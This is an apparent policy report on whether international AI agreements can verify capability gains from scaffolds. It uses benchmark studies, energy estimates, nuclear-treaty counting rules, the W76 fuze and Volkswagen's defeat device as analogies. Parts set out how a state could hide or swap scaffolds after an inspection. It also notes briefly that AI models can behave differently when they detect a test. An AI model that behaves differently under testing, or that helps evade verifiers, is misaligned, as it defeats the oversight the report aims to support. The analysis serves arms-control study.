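Their calculation for Toolformer illustrates this. Toolformer is a small language model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On questions about facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, a much larger model without tools.

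- Training compute of Toolformer: C = 1.5 × 10²² FLOP
- Training compute of GPT-3: 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP
- Toolformer did better than GPT-3, so C′ is more than 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP
- C′ ÷ C is more than 20

The result is a lower bound, since nobody knows how large a model without tools would have to be to match Toolformer exactly. It also holds only for those tests. In translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement even with a translation tool, so the gain there was a factor of about 1.

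Toolformer changed the model's weights, but some of the other cases involved only a scaffold. One of these, LATS, lets a model explore several courses of action, test them and back up when one fails. GPT-3.5 inside LATS outperformed GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt on a set of programming problems. Davidson and colleagues estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. LATS also used about 80 times as much inference.

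The study covered five kinds of enhancement: teaching models to use tools, better prompts, scaffolds, methods for choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Most of the gains were above 5 and some were above 20. Enhancements that required fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and the prompts and scaffolds used none.

These figures are now historical, since they date from 2023 and describe GPT-3 and its contemporaries. Davidson and colleagues estimated them entirely from other researchers' published results. They had little confidence in any single estimate, but thought that the estimates together indicated the typical size of the effect at the time. They also warned that an enhancement with a gain of 5 on one test is not as useful as five times the training compute, because a bigger training run usually improves a model at nearly everything.

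Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a scaffold brings a gain of 10 on some dangerous task. On that task, a model trained at the cap and using the scaffold would perform like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP without it.

The unit can't express every improvement, however. If a model can't do a task at all without a scaffold, such as operating laboratory equipment, no amount of extra training compute gives a fair comparison. Astra's gain is similarly hard to calculate, because doing so requires a model that scores 99.9% with the Standard harness, and no model had come close when ARC Prize published the result.

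### Evidence that elaborate scaffolds add little

More recent experiments usually compare different scaffolds on the same model. Some of the effects are small. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, changed one instruction in an agent built on Codex. The new wording encouraged the model to stop and report when it had difficulty, after which a small program resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal but no advice. Rodionov tested this with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at two effort levels each. The average score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by between 1.37 and 7.29 points. On a set of mazes, it rose in seven of eight comparisons, by at most 5.23 points. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, the changes were small and went in both directions.

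The gains on the games and mazes are large for one changed instruction, but the new version also used more tokens, so Rodionov cannot separate the effect of better guidance from that of more computing.

The research organization METR (2026) provides the best evidence against large scaffold gains. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. It usually uses two simple scaffolds of its own. ReAct takes one action, checks the result and repeats. Triframe gets advice before each step, has the model propose several actions, and carries out the highest-rated one. Skeptics objected that commercial scaffolds would do better because companies put much more effort into them. So METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its earlier measurements.

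METR then resampled its data many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, in case it had run out, and the result barely changed.

Part of the explanation may be that companies design these products for interactive use. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. METR concedes that its versions of the two products had some flaws and that a model trained specifically for Codex might do better in Codex, but it doubts that this would more than double the time horizon.

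METR found that extensive engineering beyond ReAct adds little when an agent works alone on long technical tasks. ReAct is itself a scaffold that supplies the loop, the tools and a record of earlier results, so METR's result does not show that a model needs no scaffold.

Other studies also found cases where the scaffold made little difference. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) gave coding agents a scratchpad for their thoughts and, separately, a tool for tracking competing hypotheses, and each had at most a limited effect. The agents mostly wrote in the scratchpad what they would have reasoned anyway, and seldom tracked more than one hypothesis. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can fine-tune language models on their own, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% in Claude Code and 17.3% in the open-source scaffold OpenCode, but it was the exception, and other models did better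 in their own company's scaffold. In the first round of the public ARC-AGI-3 competition, one of the three winning entries got its best score with all its extra components turned off, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026).

However, some coding results count against the skeptics, such as the gap between Claude Code and SWE-agent in the *Active-SWE* test. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* compared two ways of connecting an agent to its tools. The results of that comparison were inconclusive, but the differences between scaffolds were larger and more stable.

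### Whether new models absorb the gains

Even a large gain may not last if the next model can do without the scaffold. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which outside researchers first got from GPT-3 with a special prompt. OpenAI then developed the idea internally and trained it into o1, a model that reasons before it answers without being asked. The foundation expects the best general ideas in harnesses to follow the same path. Davidson and colleagues saw an early sign of this. They estimated the gain from step-by-step prompts at about 9 on some mathematics tests, but their estimate was smaller for more recent models.

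Astra's results strongly support the idea. With the same kind of bare harness, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra, a gain of 55 points, compared with the 37 the adapter added. Astra invented a compact notation for recording positions, rules and unfinished plans in its notes. When ARC Prize let it run code in another harness, it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a path, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. Scaffold developers used to write programs like these by hand.

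But the adapter still raised the score of Astra, the newest model, by 36 points at the same reasoning effort. OpenAI trains its models to rely on reasoning they wrote earlier, so a scaffold that preserves this reasoning may matter more than it did for older models.

Rodionov also found that an agent with a scaffold specific to ARC-AGI-3 still outperformed the general agent, even with GPT-5.6 Sol, although the specific scaffold supplied no extra rules or solutions. One difference was the reset after a lost game. The general agent had a description of how to reset, but the model did not use it reliably. When a simple script took over the resets, the agent recovered between 34% and 60% of the gap.

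According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 completed all the levels when it ran inside a harness that Nvidia had built, although its earlier ARC-AGI-3 score was only 30.2%. This claim is harder to judge because TNW does not say whether these were the public games. If they were, the result would mean less, since the foundation has released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves.

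The skeptics are right about long technical tasks on which an agent already has a loop, a command line and a record of its work. More elaborate planning or note-taking often changes little there, although the bug-fixing results show exceptions. Scaffolds matter more on long, unfamiliar tasks where they control what the model remembers, and on puzzles that allow many attempts and a comparison of the answers. They also help when the developer knows something useful about a task's format, though a scaffold built on that knowledge may be useless elsewhere. A tester who ran Astra only through the Standard harness would have badly underestimated how well it plays these games.

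A scaffold's advantage can be short-lived. Land submitted his system on December 15, 2025, and by the time he wrote his paper, newer models had narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. But he published the code, so anyone can put a newer model into it. He expects the same design to raise the scores of stronger models too, by a smaller margin each time.

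## When software searches for better scaffolds: the Darwin Gödel Machine

The ten engineers in the earlier comparison thought of every change to their scaffold themselves. Software can search for changes day and night, but each trial needs inference, and a long search might use enough computing for a verifier to notice. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a useful test because its developers estimated what a search costs.

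The name refers to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Nobody can prove this for a practical AI agent, so Zhang and colleagues test each new version on programming tasks instead.

### How the agent rewrites itself

The search starts with one simple agent. It runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), an Anthropic model whose weights never change, and has two tools. One runs commands, and the other opens files and can change a file only by overwriting all of it. The search then produces 80 new versions, each in five steps:

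1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. OpenAI's model o1 reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and edits its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest versions attempt another 140.
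5. The program adds the child to the archive if it works and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The chance that the program picks a version as a parent is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n)

Here a is the share of tasks the version solved and n is the number of its working children. A version that solved 50% of its tasks and has nine children gets 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. One that solved 20% and has no children gets about 0.047, so the program is almost as likely to pick it.

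Weak versions get this chance because they can lead to strong ones. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored below their own parents. The search reached only 23.0% when Zhang and colleagues dropped the archive and always edited the latest working version, and 39.7% when they always chose the highest scorer as the parent.

### What the search gained

The full method raised the score from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects that people have confirmed can be solved. OpenHands solved 51.0% of these tasks with the same model. It was then the best open-source agent whose result the benchmark's organizers had reproduced. On Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in several programming languages, a separate search raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

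The edits resemble what a human programmer would try. The file tool could now show selected lines and replace a single passage. The agent also began to check its own repairs. If a repair was empty or changed only test files, the agent started over, up to three attempts. Later versions made several attempts and had a model choose the best one.

Self-modification explains only part of the gain. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the edits without benefiting from the improvements, and the search still reached 39.0%, or 19 of the 30 points gained.

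The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the search chose its best agent using the same tasks that produced the headline result. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but 30.7% of the whole benchmark. The model that diagnosed failures also had access to the hidden tests for each task. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and edits and found no sign of memorized answers.

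For an arms-control verifier, it matters whether a scaffold found with one model also helps the next model. Zhang and colleagues tested this by putting other models into the starting agent and into the best agent from each search.

| Test | Model | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
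| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini, used in the search | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The gains on SWE-bench carried over to other models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, gained more than the model used in the search. On Polyglot, other models gained about one point. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements are general, but the Polyglot figures hardly support this. The Polyglot search may mostly have fixed weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

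### Faster searches in 2026

The search in *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the work to the model. A coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, gets a folder with the code, scores and complete logs of all earlier candidates. It decides what to read and what to change, with no formula for choosing a parent. Lee and colleagues think this became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved greatly. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses and takes a few hours.

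On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, the harness they found solved 76.4% with Opus 4.6, compared with 58.0% for Claude Code and 81.8% for the best hand-built entry, a score they could not reproduce from the entry's public code. They searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, so the 76.4% may be inflated too. In another search, they looked for a better way to supply a model with solved examples for olympiad mathematics. The method they found raised accuracy on 200 new problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search. A standard keyword search for examples raised it by 3.4 points.

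Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence in *HarnessFlow*. They used separate tasks for the search and the final test, and ran every harness five times. Their method keeps a tree of versions, much like Zhang and colleagues' archive, and tries 15 new candidates per benchmark. Codex with GPT-5.5 writes the candidates, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini runs them. Across six benchmarks, the resulting harnesses averaged 69.5%, compared with 58.6% for the benchmarks' own reference agents. Codex, the best of four hand-built products tested, averaged 64.8% with the same small model. However, Codex is a general product, while the search produced a separate harness for each benchmark.

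The score rose by 21.7 points on WebShop, a simulated online store, but by only 4.2 points on a set of hard programming exercises. On SWE-bench Verified it rose from 67.1% to 75.4%. The same harness had scored 79.2% on the tasks used in the search, which shows that search scores can overstate performance even when the designers are careful.

Other researchers have developed the idea further. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) lets an agent learn from its runs on several tasks, or from another agent's run on the same task, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine relied on a single failed run. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) fixes the tasks and test procedure so that researchers can compare search methods.

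All these searches need a program that can grade the result, which Hong and colleagues name as a limit of their method. This requirement would hinder a state less in hacking, where a program can often check whether a break-in worked, than in laboratory science.

### The computing behind one search

Zhang and colleagues estimate that one search on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost $22,000. Sixty task attempts cost about $350, or nearly $6 each. At that rate, $22,000 would pay for fewer than 4,000 attempts, while the ten engineers in the earlier comparison made 100,000 attempts.

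To convert the bill into energy, suppose that the average price was $3 per million tokens and that each token took 0.6 mWh, as in that comparison:

- $22,000 ÷ $3 per million tokens = 7.3 billion tokens
- 7.3 billion tokens × 0.6 mWh = 4.4 MWh
- 4.4 MWh ÷ 336 hours = 13 kW on average

That is the power use of about 11 American households. Colossus would use 4.4 MWh in 53 seconds. If discounts for repeated text had cut the average price to 30 cents, the search would have used 44 MWh, which Colossus would use in about nine minutes.

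The price of electricity gives an upper limit on the search's energy use that doesn't depend on either guess. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, $22,000 buys 220 MWh, which Colossus would use in 44 minutes. The search could have used more only if the model providers charged less than they paid for electricity.

The 4.4 MWh would run an H100 for 4,400 hours, enough for at most 3.2 × 10²² FLOP. That is about a tenth of the computing that trained GPT-3 and a thirtieth of 10²⁴ FLOP, the strictest cap in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. Three months of training at Colossus could use nearly 40,000 times the search's maximum. Such a cap would not apply to the search anyway, because the search trains nothing.

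Hong and colleagues do not report the total cost of their search, but their settings allow an estimate. On SWE-bench they ran 16 harnesses, including the original, five times each on 100 tasks. At 17 cents a run, those 8,000 runs cost about $1,400. That would buy at most 1.8 billion tokens from GPT-5.4-mini, which would take about 1.1 MWh to process. By the same method, the searches on all six benchmarks cost roughly $11,000 to $22,000 in total, mostly for one benchmark of long web searches. These estimates leave out the coding agent that wrote the candidates and the models that graded answers and played customers in some tests.

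Many governments could afford to run about 760 copies of Zhang and colleagues' search at once, which would cost about $17 million. The copies would draw an average of 10 MW in total, enough to show up in satellite images. But the extra searches would probably not add much. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the average of the best scores on the search tasks had reached 71.5% after three candidates, and the next twelve added only 2.7 points. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have continued to improve their agent.

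### Writing, searching and running

Writing a scaffold by hand mainly takes people's time. An automatic search replaces much of that time with inference. Either way, a state develops each scaffold once, but using it takes inference on every task, and the total inference for running it has no natural upper limit.

Suppose a government runs 100,000 copies of a finished agent around the clock to look for weaknesses in other countries' software, and each copy processes one million tokens an hour. At 0.6 mWh a token, each copy needs 600 watts, and together they need 60 MW and about 60,000 chips. Every four and a half minutes, they would use as much energy as the whole Darwin Gödel Machine search.

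| Activity | Energy |
|---|---|
| One search by Hong and colleagues' method on SWE-bench | 1 MWh |
| One Darwin Gödel Machine search on SWE-bench | 4 MWh |
| Ten engineers testing their own edits for three months | 60 MWh |
| 100,000 agents working for three months | 130,000 MWh |
| Colossus at full power for three months | 648,000 MWh |

An agreement that limited inference would affect the search for a scaffold differently from its use. Suppose it allowed a state no more than 1,000 H100s outside monitored data centers. The Darwin Gödel Machine search needs an average of 13 chips over its two weeks, so the limit would not slow it. But 1,000 chips could run only about 1,650 of the 100,000 agents. The limit would not reveal the scaffold to inspectors, but it would prevent the state from using it on the scale it wanted.

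Such a limit also weakens scaffolds that work well because they use a lot of inference. Johan Land's puzzle solver, for example, cost 20 times as much per puzzle as the model alone. Zhang and colleagues found that their better agents cost more to run than the first one, though some expensive versions did worse than cheaper ones.

How much protection this offers depends on what the state wants to do. Watching a whole population's messages takes continuous work by many agents. But a few hundred agents working for a week may be enough to steal one set of plans, and a limit of 1,000 chips would permit that.

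Development and use are not always separate, either. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own scaffold, especially its tools, while repairing software. An inspector looking for a period of development before such an agent went into service might find that there was none.

### Cheaper runs under the same limit

The main objection to limits on inference is that the same chips can do more work each year. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues paid nearly $6 per attempt on SWE-bench Verified, and their best agent solved half the tasks. In 2026 Hong and colleagues paid 17 cents and solved three quarters. The two teams used different selections of tasks, and price is an imperfect guide to energy use. But if energy use fell 34-fold too, the 1,000 permitted chips could do the work of about 56,000 of the agents in the example. All 100,000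 agents would need less than 2 MW, which satellites could easily miss.

Better scaffolds account for part of the saving. On the benchmark of long web searches, Hong and colleagues' method cut the cost per task from $2.29 to 95 cents and raised the score from 72.4% to 76.9%. At that cost, the same chips could handle about 2.4 times as many searches. Lee and colleagues' best harness for sorting texts into categories beat a leading hand-built one by 7.7 points and added less than a quarter as much text to the model's input.

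A good scaffold can make up for a smaller model. Hong and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini and the larger GPT-5.4 on three of their benchmarks. The small model, using the harnesses from the search, averaged 77.4% at about 8 cents a task. The large model, using the plain reference agents, averaged 74.2% at 23 cents. The small model's lead came entirely from the online store benchmark, and it was about two points behind on the other two. Still, a state with little money for inference could get roughly the same work done on a third of the budget.

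The search does not always save money. On a test of customer service conversations, it raised the score by 18 points but also raised the cost per task from 7 to 12 cents. A state that wants the best result on a hard task may still choose the expensive scaffold, and a limit on chips would then constrain it. For routine work, though, a fixed limit would allow more work every year. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring under the agreement more ordinary companies that run AI models for their own business.

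## Earlier improvements that inspectors could not see: a warhead fuze and Volkswagen's engine software

A limit on chips would leave a state free to get more work out of each chip. Nuclear arms treaties had the same gap, because they limited the number of warheads but a government could still make each one more effective. The United States did so with a new fuze for the W76, the most numerous warhead in its arsenal. Official tests also missed what Volkswagen's engine software did. The company's cars passed the emissions test for years, until engineers measured their emissions on the road.

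### How the fuze works

A fuze determines when a warhead explodes. In *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability*, Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017) estimate how much the new fuze helps in an attack on a Russian missile silo. The US military assumes that the strongest silos can withstand a blast pressure of 10,000 pounds per square inch. A 100-kiloton warhead like the W76 produces that pressure at the silo only if it explodes within a dome-shaped space above it, with a radius of about 100 meters at ground level.

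The Trident II missile, which carries the W76 on submarines, puts half its warheads within about 100 meters of the aim point. The old fuze set off the warhead at a fixed height, so only about half the warheads exploded inside the dome. Some of the others passed through the dome and exploded too far beyond it. The new fuze corrects for this in three steps:

1. At an altitude of 60 to 80 kilometers, before the air has slowed the warhead much, the fuze measures its altitude.
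2. It compares this with the altitude the warhead should have at that moment. If the warhead is too high, it will overshoot the target, and if it is too low, it will fall short.
3. It sets the height of the explosion so that an overshooting warhead explodes while it is still inside the dome.

A warhead that falls far short hits the ground before it reaches the dome, so the fuze cannot correct the miss by changing the burst height. Planners therefore aim about 100 meters beyond the silo, so that most misses are overshoots, which the fuze can correct. The missile itself is no more accurate than before.

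Kristensen and colleagues calculate that one warhead with the new fuze has an 86% chance of destroying the silo. They describe this as tripling the warhead's killing power, because it would take three of the old warheads to do as well:

- Three old warheads: 1 − (1 − 0.5)³ = 0.875
- One new warhead: 0.86

The factor of three refers to the number of warheads an attacker needs, while a single warhead is only about 1.7 times as likely to succeed. The compute-equivalent gain that Davidson and colleagues proposed for AI similarly expresses an improvement in quality as a quantity of compute.

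The difference is largest when an attacker wants to destroy nearly everything. Kristensen and colleagues consider an attack with two warheads on each of Russia's 136 silos. They estimate that, if no missiles failed in flight, about 34 silos would survive the old warheads and about three the new ones. In a later article that Nukewatch reposted as *Biden's 'new' nuclear strategy and the super-fuse that sets it off*, Postol wrote only that the fuze "more than doubles" the missile's ability to destroy silos. All these estimates come from outside analysts using public figures for accuracy and explosive yield.

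### Why the treaty count stayed the same

The Navy received the first W76-1, a warhead with the new fuze, in February 2009, and by early 2017 it had about 506 of them on submarines. The New START Treaty, which the United States and Russia observed from 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. For missiles, the treaty counted each reentry vehicle, the cone that protects a warhead as it falls through the atmosphere, as one warhead. The fuze sits in the tip of the cone. Inspectors at a submarine base could confirm how many cones a missile carried, but the new fuze did not change that number.

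The United States did not break the treaty either, since it expressly allowed both sides to modernize their weapons. By the threefold estimate, the 506 warheads could be as effective against the hardest silos as about 1,500 older ones, but they still counted as 506 under the treaty.

The fuze was part of a program to extend the warhead's service life, but the Navy made little secret of its other purpose. In 1997 Rear Admiral George Nanos, who directed the Navy's missile program, wrote publicly that the warhead would improve significantly "just by changing the fuze". The Energy Department's plans from the same period also described this purpose. Kristensen and colleagues think policymakers missed the significance because the change looked minor to people without technical training.

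Several Russian specialists replied in the Russian International Affairs Council's *U.S. Nuclear Warheads' Scary Modernization*. Viktor Yesin, a retired colonel general, wrote that Russia's leaders already knew about this and had taken it into account. Major General Vladimir Dvorkin said specialists had known the method for about 20 years and that Russia was probably using it too. He also doubted that the United States would use such a light warhead against silos when it had the W88, which is more than four times as powerful. Alexey Arbatov inferred that Moscow wasn't very worried, since it was putting new heavy missiles into the same vulnerable silos.

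Others took the matter more seriously. Dmitry Stefanovich argued that the danger lay in the warheads the improvement would free for other targets. Alexander Antonov thought that Russia might eventually have to ignore New START's limits, mainly the one on deployed warheads, because of this and other American programs. His argument shows how an improvement that breaks no rule can still weaken an agreement, because a side that believes the permitted weapons have become much more dangerous is no longer reassured by a limit on their number.

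A scaffold could have the same effect on an agreement that counts chips or limits training runs, since the system does more while the counted items stay the same. But the fuze was much harder to produce and spread than a scaffold, which only has to be copied. The Navy had made the fuze project formal by 1998 and planned five flight tests. By the end of 2016, the government had built roughly 1,200 of the 1,600 warheads it planned, each with its own fuze.

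Outsiders could also estimate the fuze's effect because they knew the warhead's yield, its accuracy and the strength of the target. Nobody can calculate a scaffold's gain that way. ARC Prize had to run GPT-6 Astra with both of its harnesses to learn how much their results differed.

### Rules for what satellites could not see

American and Soviet negotiators knew that satellites could not look inside a missile or a bomber. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, therefore required each side to make some differences visible. The treaty counted bombers but not tankers toward its limit. An aircraft of a bomber type was exempt only if it had "functionally related observable differences", visible features that showed it could not do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union had to give such features to 31 Myasishchev tankers within six months of the treaty's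 entry into force.

A painted mark would not have met this standard, because the visible feature had to be related to what the aircraft could do. No such rule could work for a scaffold, which has no visible physical features. A developer could label its software as limited to customer service, but the label, like the paint, would be unrelated to what the software could do.

SALT II also protected each side's ability to monitor the other's missile tests. During a flight test, a missile radios measurements of its performance to the ground, and the other side can listen in. The treaty let each side encrypt this telemetry unless the encryption impeded verification, which left room for disagreement about which measurements the other side needed. The United States never ratified SALT II, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, but Presidents Carter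 and Reagan agreed to comply as long as the Soviet Union did. When Reagan abandoned the treaty in 1986, he cited encrypted telemetry among the Soviet violations, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

The rule worked at all only because missile tests are hard to hide. A missile has to fly a long way, usually where foreign radar can track it. Scaffold tests run inside a computer, and developers usually encrypt the connection anyway to protect their business.

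A satellite can photograph a silo but can't show how many warheads are on the missile inside, so negotiators used flight tests instead. SALT II counted launchers rather than individual warheads, with a lower ceiling for launchers of missiles that carried several independently aimed warheads. If either side had tested one launcher of a type with such a missile, every launcher of that type fell under the lower ceiling. The treaty also barred both sides from testing or deploying an existing type of land-based missile with more warheads than it had already carried in a test. The American Minuteman III, for example, had flown with seven, although the Air Force deployed it with no more than three.

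The *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* of 1991, known as START I, counted each missile of a new type as carrying the largest number of warheads used in any flight test of that type, even if it actually carried fewer. If a missile only simulated the release of a warhead during a test, the treaty counted that as a warhead too.

A state could still have kept the number low by testing a large missile with only one warhead. START I therefore set a minimum based on the missile's throw-weight, roughly the weight it can deliver:

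minimum count = 40% of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest warhead tested, rounded down

If a new missile could deliver 2,500 kilograms and its lightest tested warhead weighed 150 kilograms, dividing 40 percent of the first figure by the second gave 6.67. The missile therefore counted as carrying at least six warheads, even if it had been tested with only one.

An AI agreement could do the same by rating a model at the best result anyone has obtained from it, regardless of the scaffold its developer declares. GPT-6 Astra's rating on ARC-AGI-3 would then be 99.9% instead of 62.7%. The rating would apply to every copy of the model, just as START I's count applied to every missile of a type.

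The comparison with missiles doesn't hold for the minimum count. A missile's throw-weight limits how many warheads it can carry, so negotiators could estimate its potential without a test. No similar measurement shows how much a better scaffold could improve a model's performance. The rating would record only the best result so far, and a secret scaffold could exceed it the next day, whereas radar had a fair chance of catching a missile test that exceeded the maximum.

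New START dropped the attributed numbers. The two sides instead counted the reentry vehicles actually on each missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. This count depended on inspectors, who could visit bases and compare a missile with the other side's declaration.

This approach has a good record. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements, which caught the few known attempts at serious violations. Under weaker systems, inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly built a bomb despite inspections. The fuze doesn't count against the good record, which covers only breaches of what the treaties limited. Baker's lessons for AI cover only training on thousands of specialized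 chips, not scaffold projects.

### How Volkswagen's software recognized the test

American regulators limit cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and lung disease. To check a car, technicians put it on rollers in a laboratory and drive it through a fixed pattern of speeds. The pattern is public, and it is the same for every manufacturer so that the results are comparable.

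In an emissions test on rollers, the driver follows prescribed speeds but hardly turns the steering wheel. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to detect whether the car was being tested. It ran the emission controls fully during a test, but on the road it switched to instructions that made them much less effective. The engine and exhaust system were the same in both cases.

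The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned a study of how diesel cars sold in the United States performed on real roads. It expected them to do well. Engineers at West Virginia University put portable measuring instruments into three cars and drove them in California. They also drove one to Seattle and back, a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometers.

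The engineers published their report in May 2014 without naming the manufacturers. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the permitted amount. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit, except on steep rural climbs. Its results made it hard to blame the instruments or say that no diesel could meet the standard on the road. Both Volkswagens had passed when the California regulator tested them on rollers.

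The measurements showed a gap but not its cause. The EPA and the California Air Resources Board asked Volkswagen for an explanation, and the company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it began a recall of about 500,000 cars to update their software. California's regulators tested repaired cars from May 2015, in the laboratory and on the road, and found that the update had helped only a little. The regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's diesel models for 2016 until the company could explain the results. Volkswagen admitted only then that it had installed software to defeat the test.

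On September 18, 2015, the EPA issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2015. According to the notice, the cars' emissions on the road were up to 40 times the permitted level. Volkswagen soon said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

### What the road test could do

The engineers did not need to read Volkswagen's software. They could get the same cars as any customer and measure their emissions in ordinary driving, when the software did not limit emissions as it did in official tests. Three cars were enough to start the investigation because a manufacturer puts the same software into a whole model line. The treaties also relied on uniformity when they treated all missiles of a type alike.

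The regulators could also act on what they found, because the law already forbade software that defeats an emissions test and Volkswagen could not sell its new models without their approval. Even so, the first cars had been on sale for about five years before the university published its measurements, and the notice came 16 months after that.

The closest counterpart in AI is a product that anyone can buy. A verifier can subscribe to a coding agent, give it ordinary work, and compare the results with what the developer reported. The test has to cover the whole agent in normal use, because a test of the model alone would miss the scaffold, much as tests on rollers missed the instructions Volkswagen's engines followed on the road. AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test.

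But a state that builds a scaffold to break into foreign networks won't sell it, so the verifier would have no product to borrow. The state could also run one scaffold for customers and another for its own hackers on the same model, and a verifier with three subscriptions would learn nothing about the secret one.

Testing a car's emissions also differs from testing an AI agent for dangerous abilities. An engineer who measures too much nitrogen oxide once, with working instruments, has found a violation. A verifier who sees an agent fail at a dangerous task has learned only that it failed with that prompt, those tools and that amount of inference. Volkswagen's excess emissions could be measured on any ordinary drive, but a dangerous ability can stay hidden until someone uses it.

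### Software that changes after the inspection

Even if a state let inspectors examine the secret version, it could install different software after they left. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) describes this problem for autonomous weapons. Whether an armed drone chooses its own targets or waits for a person's approval may depend entirely on its software, and the two versions can look identical from outside. A state could show inspectors a drone that waits for approval, then update its whole fleet to attack without it, so a successful inspection would provide little evidence of how the drones would behave in a war.

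START I addressed a similar problem, that a side might remove warheads from its missiles and later put them back. When the United States lowered the warhead count for its Minuteman III missiles, it had to destroy the platform that held the reentry vehicles in each missile and install a new one. For other types, the rule applied to reductions of more than two warheads. Putting the warheads back would have required new hardware on every missile, whereas a software developer can restore an old version from a backup.

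The problem is worse for a scaffold than for a drone. Inspectors can count drones and examine them again later, and the state has to load new software into each one. A scaffold often runs on a central server, where one change reaches every agent at once. That change can be as small as turning on two settings, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents rewrite their own tools as they work, so the version an inspector approved might be out of date by the end of the first task.

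Repeated testing can catch some changes. California's regulators measured Volkswagen's cars again after the recall and found that the new software had not solved the problem. They could do this because the cars were still on the road and Volkswagen updated them only occasionally. An AI company may change its scaffold several times a day, and ARC Prize's cheapest full run of Astra cost about $17,300. A verifier could afford to repeat such a test occasionally, or after a change the developer reported, but not after every edit.

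## What proposed AI inspection regimes would find at a scaffold project

A verifier who lacks the resources to test an agent after every edit could ask to watch the work being done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, is one of the most detailed plans for this kind of access. It describes more than 20 ways to check how a state uses its AI chips, grouped into six layers. Each layer is a set of methods that, if fully built, could detect violations without the other five.

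Suppose two states have agreed to ban unapproved work on better scaffolds, but one employs the ten engineers anyway. As before, the engineers rent an existing model, run their agent 100,000 times in three months, and use about as much inference as 28 chips can supply. The other state's inspectors can use all six layers.

| Layer | What inspectors rely on | Could it check small-scale use of a powerful model? |
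|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records that AI chips make of their own work | Possibly |
| Network taps | Copies of data passing between chips or servers | Possibly |
| Analog sensors | Power draw, temperature and similar measurements | Unlikely |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who choose to report a violation | Unlikely |
| Interviews | Staff who give a violation away under questioning | Unlikely |
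| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, hacking | Unlikely |

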